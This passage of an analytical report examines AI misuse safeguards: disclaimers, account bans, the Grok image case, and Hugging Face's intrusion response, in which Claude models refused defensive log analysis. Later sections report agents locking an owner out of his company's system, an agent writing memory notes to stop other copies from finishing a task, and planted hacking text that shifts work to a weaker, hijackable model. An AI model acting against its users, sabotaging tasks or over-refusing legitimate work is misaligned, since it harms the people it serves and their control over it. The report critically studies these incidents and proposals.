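| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash alone reached 57.2% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Four models, from 0% to 2.1% |

Disclaimers did become less common, but the yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average, so most other models that year had already nearly stopped giving disclaimers.

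Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, while the other three models gave almost none. With equal weight for each model and type of image, the average is about 10%, which is still a fall from 2023 but a much smaller one than reported.

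The models that interpreted images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because even an accurate model can be wrong, and a patient may trust it too much. Some disclaimers may also have become less necessary as answers improved. Deciding between these views would require evidence about what patients do when a disclaimer is missing, but the study did not follow any patients.

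### Whether warnings change behaviour

Two experiments on other kinds of message suggest that many people would ignore a disclaimer. Most users in the NameDrop experiment agreed to terms they had barely looked at. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands and grew less careful over a session. A warning that appears on every answer could lose its effect too. Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer on every medical answer but adapting it to how serious the case is, which might help keep people's attention.

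A disclaimer is most likely to work when it corrects a mistake the reader wants corrected. A patient who mistakes a chatbot's guess for a diagnosis could be harmed, so she has a good reason to take the disclaimer seriously. A stalker has no such reason, because there is no mistake to correct and the harm would be to someone else.

A simple model of his decision makes the difference clearer. Suppose that having the address is worth B to him, that he thinks the chance of punishment is q, and that the punishment would cost him L. He goes ahead if:

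B > q × L

A warning that stalking is illegal can affect this only by raising his estimate of q or L. If he already knows the law, it changes neither. The warning might still discourage someone who was acting on impulse or hadn't thought about the consequences, but both users already have the address on the screen by the time they read it. A refusal withholds the address regardless of what the user believes about the law.

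The model also helps explain why a warning might work better when the company enforces its rules. A warning such as "We log these searches and report threats to the police" would give the stalker a reason to raise his estimate of q, if he believed it and the account could be traced to him.

### What the ban figures measure

Developers used to publish very little about enforcement. Klyman cites reports from 14 developers. Ten disclosed some general details of how they enforced their policies, and eight said whether users could appeal. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI.

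Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025 (2025 edition), 1.45 million for the second half (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). The last figure is nearly eight times the previous one.

The number of bans also rises when a company gains users, improves its detection or catches someone who opens accounts in bulk, so the eightfold increase doesn't show that misuse grew by the same amount. Both 2026 editions mention bans for breaking the usage policy, breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, but Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown by reason. The total could therefore include people whose only violation was using Claude from an unsupported country.

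Serious misuse probably accounts for a small share of Anthropic's account bans. Anthropic studied cyberattacks by analysing 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The study may not have included every account banned for hacking, but Anthropic banned more than two million accounts for all reasons in 2025 alone.

The appeals give a rough idea of how often a ban was wrong. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. If everyone whom Anthropic banned by mistake had appealed and won, the false-positive share would be:

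42,000 ÷ 11,400,000 ≈ 0.4%

That figure is almost certainly too low, since some people will have opened another account or switched to a competitor instead of appealing. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million people or companies would have lost an account by mistake. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Even the lower figure means tens of thousands of mistaken bans in six months, and losing an account is much worse than having one request refused.

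The figures reveal nothing about false negatives. A company can count the accounts it closes but not the misusers it never notices.

### Reports to the authorities and lawsuits

Besides banning accounts, companies can report the abuse they find. In the same six months, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, produced 12,614 of these reports. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images that have not been catalogued.

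Enforcement therefore relies on technical controls even when the rule is only text. Without the software, Anthropic would have had to wait for somebody to complain. Hash matching works because the same prohibited files circulate repeatedly and can be checked against a list of known files. No such list exists for searches for somebody's address, so the profile agent's operator would have to look for suspicious patterns or rely on complaints from victims, who may not know which service supplied the address.

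A binding policy can also support a lawsuit, though this is more useful against some users than others. Klyman expects companies that license open-weight models to comply because they fear legal trouble. But courts may decide that copyright does not protect model weights, which would undermine many open-weight licences. Some terms deal more with who pays for harm than with preventing it. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires users to cover claims that others bring against Meta over their use of the model. If a user stalks someone with the model's help, this term does not help the victim, and it protects Meta from the cost only if the stalker can be found and has money.

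### How long misuse lasted before the bans

Written rules take effect only after someone discovers a breach, so the time to discovery matters a great deal. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), investigators spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic made the case public on November 13.

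Ten days is quick for a human investigation, but an agent can do a lot in that time. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second. It succeeded against a small number of its targets. Banning the accounts stopped the attackers from using them, and notifying victims gave them a chance to limit the damage, but neither could recover information the attackers had already taken.

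A usage policy also relies on the account being used by the person who accepted it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attacker who used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The attacker had never agreed to the terms under that account, and closing it would have cut off its owner too.

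OpenAI's newest major case involved users whom its rules already excluded. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dated October 8, 2026, describes two influence campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The Iranian operators did the same. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns.

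The Iranian group used seven fake journalists to place articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the fake journalists had been publishing for about fifteen months when OpenAI reported them. Closing the accounts didn't remove the articles or stop the group from writing more without ChatGPT.

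The Russian campaign depended on ChatGPT even less. It ran a sham research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk reports that these employees, not an AI, seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but they mostly used it to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

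Those reports were useful evidence because they contained the operators' own claims of success, such as a response from a member of the European Parliament, and OpenAI could investigate which efforts had really reached an audience. It found that stories placed in established outlets spread further than posts from fake accounts. If a gate had refused the operators' first suspicious request, OpenAI might have learned much less about the campaign. That supports keeping and investigating logs, but it is a poor reason to let harmful actions go ahead, especially when the victim is one identifiable person.

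Banned users also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation, which used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Anthropic prohibits users from getting around a ban with another account, but someone who has already broken the rules is unlikely to obey that one. A ban therefore deters misuse only to the extent that a replacement account is hard to get.

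### Vetted investigators and data brokers

People-search companies relied on terms and warnings long before chatbots existed. Data brokers often sell a person's records for a few dollars. Sherman, writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complains that brokers rarely check the buyer's background seriously.

Chatbots can make these records even easier to reach. When Grok gave Futurism's reporters the home addresses of private individuals, it attributed at least some of the addresses to a data broker. The person asking Grok didn't have to accept any conditions the broker had set for its customers.

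The other chatbots that Sherman tried were more careful, but his test was also easier, because he asked for "someone's home address" without giving a name, whereas Futurism supplied names. His follow-up questions are more informative. ChatGPT at first mentioned people-search services only as a category and offered to help further if he explained why he wanted an address. When he asked for the top ten without giving a reason, it named ten and repeated some of its warnings about privacy and stalking, though a stalker could have found the same companies with a search engine.

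OSINT Industries sells a search tool for open-source intelligence (information gathered from public sources) to customers including private investigators, journalists and police forces. Its *Ethics + Compliance* promises a stricter approach, stating that the company vets every potential user "thoroughly" to ensure that their intentions are lawful and constructive, and prohibiting use of the tool to harm or harass anyone.

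If the company vets applicants as it promises, this is much better than a warning, because a stalker would have to pass the vetting before he could search. But the company doesn't explain in its statement what evidence applicants must provide, how many it turns away or whether anyone reviews their searches afterwards. Applicants' intentions can also change after the account opens, so the company would need to check individual searches too, as with verified access to AI models.

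The broker's customer and the vetted investigator may both operate under a rule against harassment, but only the investigator is asked for evidence before getting the address. An AI agent with access to an investigation service could remove that difference. If the service vets only the company that runs the agent, everyone who uses the agent can use the service under that company's approval. To prevent this, the service's terms would have to require the company to vet its users, and someone would have to check that it did.

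### Contract terms and technical safeguards in military use

Government use of AI models also raises the question of what a written rule can do alone. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on what should limit the US military's use of their models. Anthropic relied on the terms of its contract, while OpenAI said that its agreement also relied on technical safeguards.

The companies' general policies, both revised since then, allow special arrangements. Anthropic prohibits using its products to develop weapons or manage a battlefield, but its contracts with certain government customers may adjust these restrictions to fit each customer's public mission and legal powers. OpenAI must review and approve any national security use. It also requires customers to preserve human judgment over the use of force and prohibits using its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

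A contract has advantages when the customer is a government department, which has lawyers, signs its own name and can't open a new account under a false one. The contract can also draw distinctions that a classifier would struggle with, such as whether the people in a database are foreign soldiers or the country's own citizens. But the company can enforce the contract only if it finds out about a breach, which may be very difficult if the work is secret, and is willing to withdraw its product from a powerful customer.

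Technical safeguards can stop a request without waiting for an investigation, but a model asked to rank a list of names may lack information about who the people are or what will happen to them. Even if the company runs the model itself and controls the safeguards, the customer can press for an exception, and the contract then determines whether the company may refuse.

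## Case reports of safeguards that failed or blocked the wrong people

Most of the evidence so far comes from designed tests. Reports of real incidents are harder to interpret because they come from victims, journalists and companies with something to defend. They also rarely include how often a safeguard worked, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. But they can reveal problems that a test leaves out, such as a safeguard that covers one app but not another, or a refusal that harms the person making the request.

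### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users could ask the account to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. According to Newswav, the photo-editing feature dates from December 29, 2025. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests, many of them to undress women and children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

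The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each estimated how many of these images were sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describe the CCDH's method in more detail.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the estimate covers | Women | Men, women and children |
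| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | A random 20,000, from December 29 to about January 8 |
| Method | One AI model found the women, another judged whether the image was sexual, and people checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis |
| Share judged sexual | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

The two totals are closer if the CCDH's includes only women. Newswav gives that figure as almost two million, close to the Times's 1.8 million, even though the two teams used different samples and methods.

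The figure for children is less precise because the CCDH found only 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age or content would widen that range.

Neither team separated real people who had not consented from everyone else, so neither estimate measures the number of victims. The CCDH also counted underwear and swimwear as revealing clothing, so Musk's picture of himself would qualify. But some of the women were ordinary X users who objected publicly. Even if only a tenth of the CCDH's three million images showed people like them, that would be 300,000 images in eleven days.

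X restricted Grok in stages.

| Date | What X did | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 (January 9 in Newswav's account) | Limited image creation by Grok's X account to people who paid for certain features | Paying users could make the same requests |
| January 14 | Stopped the X account from producing real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | Users could turn to Grok's own app and website |

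The payment requirement applied regardless of what people asked for, so subscribers with a grudge against someone could still make the images. But it reduced the number of images significantly, presumably because most people making them were unwilling to pay or to link a bank card to their requests.

The January 14 rule addressed the content. When Conger and colleagues published their findings in the Times on January 22, Grok's X account was ignoring most requests for bikinis, but it still dressed women in slightly less revealing clothes. The app and website still produced sexual content in private. Engadget also cited reports that the app was still undressing real people. These checks are good evidence that gaps remained, but they don't establish how often the new rule failed, because the Times doesn't say how many attempts it made and Engadget was relaying what others had found.

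The public figures also don't show how much the restrictions reduced the total number of images. Researchers could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly, but nobody outside the company could count the private ones. If some users moved to the app after January 14, the public figures would have fallen by more than the misuse did.

This case was easier for a gate than the request for a home address, because a request to undress the woman in an uploaded photo contains most of the evidence a gate needs. It doesn't show whether she agreed, but if a gate refused without asking, the main loss would be jokes like Musk's. X blocked many of these requests within about two weeks of the surge, so the most likely explanation for the failure is that nobody had put an adequate control in place before the launch, not that the technology was too limited.

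X said it remained committed to "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Its written rules may have had some effect, but millions of the images still appeared.

The Grok case matters for anyone subject to the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which has applied since December 2, 2026. Banning such images in the terms of service would do very little to keep a system from producing them. Blocking them takes a control at the point where the system makes the image, behind every app and website that uses it. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so a provider can have this problem without advertising a tool for undressing people.

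### The defenders whom Claude refused

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over a weekend in July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no sign of tampering with the public models. The company did not yet know which model the system used. OpenAI later acknowledged that it was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not yet released.

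Hugging Face wanted language models to reconstruct an intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving them large amounts of the attacker's actual commands and code. It first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The company said the analysis took hours, while such work would usually take days.

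The disclosure did not name the models that had refused. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". This evidence concerns one developer's models, so it doesn't establish that every leading American model would have refused. It also doesn't establish that Anthropic's models refused everything.

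Hugging Face blamed safeguards that can't tell someone responding to an attack from someone launching one. An attacker might submit the same commands to improve them. As with the process server, the text didn't include the deciding fact, which was that a break-in was under way at Hugging Face. If the company had already held a verified permission for defensive work, a gate could have checked that instead.

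It isn't clear whether a content classifier around the model blocked the requests or the model declined them because of its training. This affects the remedy because a provider can turn off a separate classifier for one trusted customer much more easily than it can remove a trained refusal.

A job like this is also unusually sensitive to false positives. Suppose Hugging Face had divided the log into 170 requests of 100 events each, and the safeguard wrongly blocked only 2% of such requests. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting the whole log through would be:

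0.98¹⁷⁰ ≈ 3%

Classifiers are so useful against a weapons project because the project needs many answers in a row. An honest investigator working through an attacker's logs also needs many answers in a row, so the same classifiers can obstruct the investigation. The blocked answers would probably be the most important ones, since a classifier is most likely to flag the part of a log where the attacker did something serious.

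Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and Fortune both rely on Hugging Face's description of the episode, so there is only one source for what the models refused. The July 16 disclosure contains no count of blocked requests and no estimate of the time lost to them. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, since hosting them is a large part of its business. The account is still credible, because a company in the middle of a break-in had little reason to invent a problem with its tools, and over-refusal on security topics is well documented. But the size of the harm is unknown, and it may have been small, because the company had a capable substitute and the hardware to run it.

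A smaller victim might have had more trouble doing the same analysis. In the comments below the disclosure, one reader asked whether a company with only a few graphics processors could do it, and another replied that four small desktop AI machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2. That is only a commenter's estimate, and even a firm that can afford the machines would need to have them before an attack.

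Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, and noted that running it on their own systems also keeps stolen credentials from leaving those systems. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further in Fortune (2026) a few days later, arguing that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Attackers already have agents that operate without guardrails, so he thinks that defenders need the same capabilities and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone.

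But "everyone" includes attackers. Delangue's argument works if attackers already have equally good tools, because an open release then helps defence more than attack. It works less well for a model much stronger than anything attackers can get. This attack doesn't show which situation is more common. Part of it came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the attack is poor evidence of what an ordinary criminal can do with a downloaded model.

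The episode fits the earlier distinction between a harmful user and a wayward agent. According to Fortune, the AI was completing a task and did not know it was hacking anybody. The attack therefore came from wayward agents, but the defenders were hindered by a safeguard against harmful users.

### The agents that locked out a user

In November 2026, a group of AI agents reportedly locked a man out of his own company's AI system. His cofounder, Simeon Campos, described the incident in a post about an "agent swarm". Two days after the incident, Campos concluded that the agents' safety training had caused it, and he set out his argument on the forum LessWrong on November 22 in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026). In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) reports second-hand that the lockout lasted more than 24 hours.

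The agents themselves shut the cofounder out, by taking steps that their user hadn't requested and presumably didn't want. An action gate with an intent check, such as Google's, is meant to stop this kind of action. A simpler precaution would have been to give the agents no permission to change the owner's access.

### Do strong safeguards cause misaligned behaviour?

Campos calls the incident the clearest example he knows of a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user wants).

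Developers train models to resist persuasion better than any human can, even when skilled people spend hours trying to get forbidden help. This requires instilling something like deep suspicion of anything connected with the forbidden subject. The suspicion spreads to innocent work on related subjects, where the model starts to treat its own user as an enemy. There it may also develop "Omohundro drives". Steve Omohundro argued that systems with goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire power because doing so helps with almost any goal.

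Campos describes the result in the language of trauma and paranoia, but his argument doesn't need the metaphor. He predicts that a model will act against its users more often as a task gets closer to a subject it was heavily trained to refuse.

This is partly plausible, because training does affect behavior beyond its examples, as when models refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. But those models only declined to help. Seizing control of someone's system is a large step beyond that, and the evidence of over-refusal doesn't show whether models would take it.

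One incident cannot establish that safeguards caused the lockout. Agents also harm their users' interests when no forbidden subject is involved. In Ji and colleagues' tests of auto mode, the agent attempted many unsafe actions during routine chores that would not have triggered a refusal. The agents in Campos's company could have misread an instruction or followed misleading text in a file. One agent could also have passed a mistaken suspicion to another as an instruction. Fitting the facts of a single case doesn't make safeguards a better explanation than these alternatives. Campos writes that he had long expected safeguards to cause this sort of problem, which may have made him more inclined to blame them.

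He also points out that recent incidents have clustered around cybersecurity. That is some evidence for his view, but security work would produce more incidents even if he were wrong, because agents doing it often hold passwords and administrative powers that let them do more damage than an agent drafting a newsletter can.

To his credit, Campos doesn't ask anyone to accept the theory on the strength of the lockout. He proposes three experiments.

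Researchers would write prompts ranging from work close to cybersecurity, the forbidden subject, to work plainly unrelated to it, and measure how often the model acted against the user or took drastic, power-seeking steps. Campos predicts that such behavior would rise steeply near cybersecurity, and notes that teams outside the AI companies could run the test.

A rise would be ambiguous if the security tasks also gave the agent more power. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the tools and permissions the same in every task. For example, the agent could always be able to suspend accounts, whether it was sorting invoices or reviewing a suspicious program. They would also need to test a version of the model without the refusal training, since the same rise in that version would suggest some other cause.

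Campos asks OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate from their private data what fraction of recent weeks' serious cyber incidents involved their closed models. Because the two companies dominate the market, he suggests that each could double its figure to approximate the total. If the total exceeds 50%, he thinks it would be an easy decision to remove the cyber safeguards trained into the models, since attackers are evidently getting past them.

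Doubling one company's figure to estimate the total is unreliable when the two companies' shares differ. If Anthropic's models were involved in 45 of 100 incidents and OpenAI's in 10, the true total would be 55%, but Anthropic would estimate 90% and OpenAI 20%. The companies could fix this by adding their figures together.

A more serious problem is that the experiment counts only attacks that happened. Suppose 60 of 100 serious attacks used closed models. The figure would be 60% whether the safeguards had prevented ten other attacks or a thousand. A high share for closed models could even be a reason to keep the safeguards, since it suggests that attackers prefer those models, in which case removing the remaining obstacles could make matters a good deal worse. If most attackers used open-weight models instead, they would gain little from weaker safeguards on closed ones, and removing those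 safeguards would do less harm.

Campos suspects that safeguards trained into a model distort its behaviour more than the content filters around it do. He also thinks, with low confidence, that filters alone might cause trouble, because a triggered filter can end the agent's run and an agent might act to avoid that. He suggests testing models with weaker and stronger cyber safeguards, each with filters ranging from none to very strict, and comparing the agents' behaviour across all combinations.

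This is the best of the three experiments because it varies the supposed cause. Campos gives Anthropic's Mythos models as an example of reduced safeguards, but Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 had the same weights and differed in the classifiers around them. Comparing them would therefore test the effect of filters but not of trained refusals. To test trained refusals, the developer would have to train two versions of a model that differed only in their refusal training. Researchers should also vary whether the agent has any information about the filter, since a filter it has never encountered in training or in its instructions can hardly influence its plans.

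It would also be useful to rerun the cofounder's task with the same files, tools and number of agents, and with the trained safeguards present in half the runs. This might take many runs, because if the lockout happens once in a thousand attempts, a team that tried 100 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

Campos gives his best guess before the results are in. He would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that end an agent's run, and support a large effort to get defensive tools into use. For biology, he would keep the classifiers and remove the refusals trained into the model. He accepts that unskilled attackers would get more dangerous help, but expects law-abiding companies to gain more. He also thinks the misalignment that current safeguards cause may be the greater danger.

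The proposal for biology is easier to defend than the one for cybersecurity. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, classifiers stopped far more jailbreaks than trained refusals did. Removing the refusals would therefore weaken protection against a skilled attacker less than it might seem, although only the classifiers would be left to handle plain requests. For cybersecurity, Campos would give up most of both layers, so operators would have to rely mainly on finding misuse after it happened. The refusals that defenders at Hugging Face met do support his argument, but those defenders needed permission to do a particular job, a much smaller change than removing the safeguards for everyone.

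### Refusing by stopping

hadad, writing four days after Campos, considers safeguards and refusals "absolutely necessary" and objects only to the way some systems carry them out. A refusal becomes "destructive" when the system acts against the user instead of merely declining. Besides the lockout, hadad gives the example of an agent that writes notes into its memory files so that other copies of the agent won't complete the task.

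In another of hadad's examples, an attacker plants text about hacking in something the agent reads. The topic triggers a safeguard around the model, and the system hands the work to a weaker model that is easier to hijack. Anthropic passes flagged requests to an older model, which makes a false positive less disruptive for an honest user, but the same switch could help an attacker when an agent is reading hostile text. How much it helps depends on how well the older model resists such text, and hadad gives no measurements.

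Hadad proposes instead that the agent stop and that either it or the safeguard tell the user that it can't continue. The company, not the agent, decides whether to close the account or, in severe cases, notify the authorities.

The most persuasive argument for this rule is that an outsider can supply anything that triggers a refusal. If an agent locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker can shut down a business by making an innocent employee appear guilty. The attacker can do much less damage if a refusal only stops the task.

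Hadad's argument about training is more speculative. Developers teach refusals in much the same way as other behaviour, so a model that learns to sabotage users who seem to deserve it may learn that sabotage is acceptable more generally. This resembles Campos's claim that safety training spreads in unwanted ways, and it needs the same kind of evidence. But the remedy it leads to is much easier to adopt, because a developer can forbid agents to act against their users without first proving what caused the lockout or removing any refusal.

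Hadad argues against doing more than sending a dangerous user a polite message. Serious attackers can run an agent in an isolated environment where it can't reach anything they value, so the punishment would fall mostly on ordinary users. One worry is that an agent doing routine maintenance at a hospital could mistake the work for an attack and lock the medical records. The doctors might be unable to persuade it to unlock them, because developers train models to resist compelling excuses, which jailbreakers also use.

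The people-search agent is a harder case. If it suspects that a user is stalking a woman, it could email her a warning. That would be an action against the user, but it might save her life. If the user is actually a process server, the warning could help the woman avoid being served, and if he is an old friend, the agent would be falsely accusing him of a crime. Under hadad's rule, the agent would stop and leave the decision to the company, which can at least check the account and phone someone. That is the right rule for most cases, provided that someone at the company reads the alert promptly. Hadad allows exceptions in "very extreme cases" but doesn't say what they are.

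Stopping can also do harm, which hadad doesn't address. An agent that quits halfway through maintenance may leave the hospital's records offline, just like one that locks them on purpose. Operators can reduce this danger by having the gate review the whole job before the agent switches anything off, and by giving the agent a safe way to undo unfinished work.
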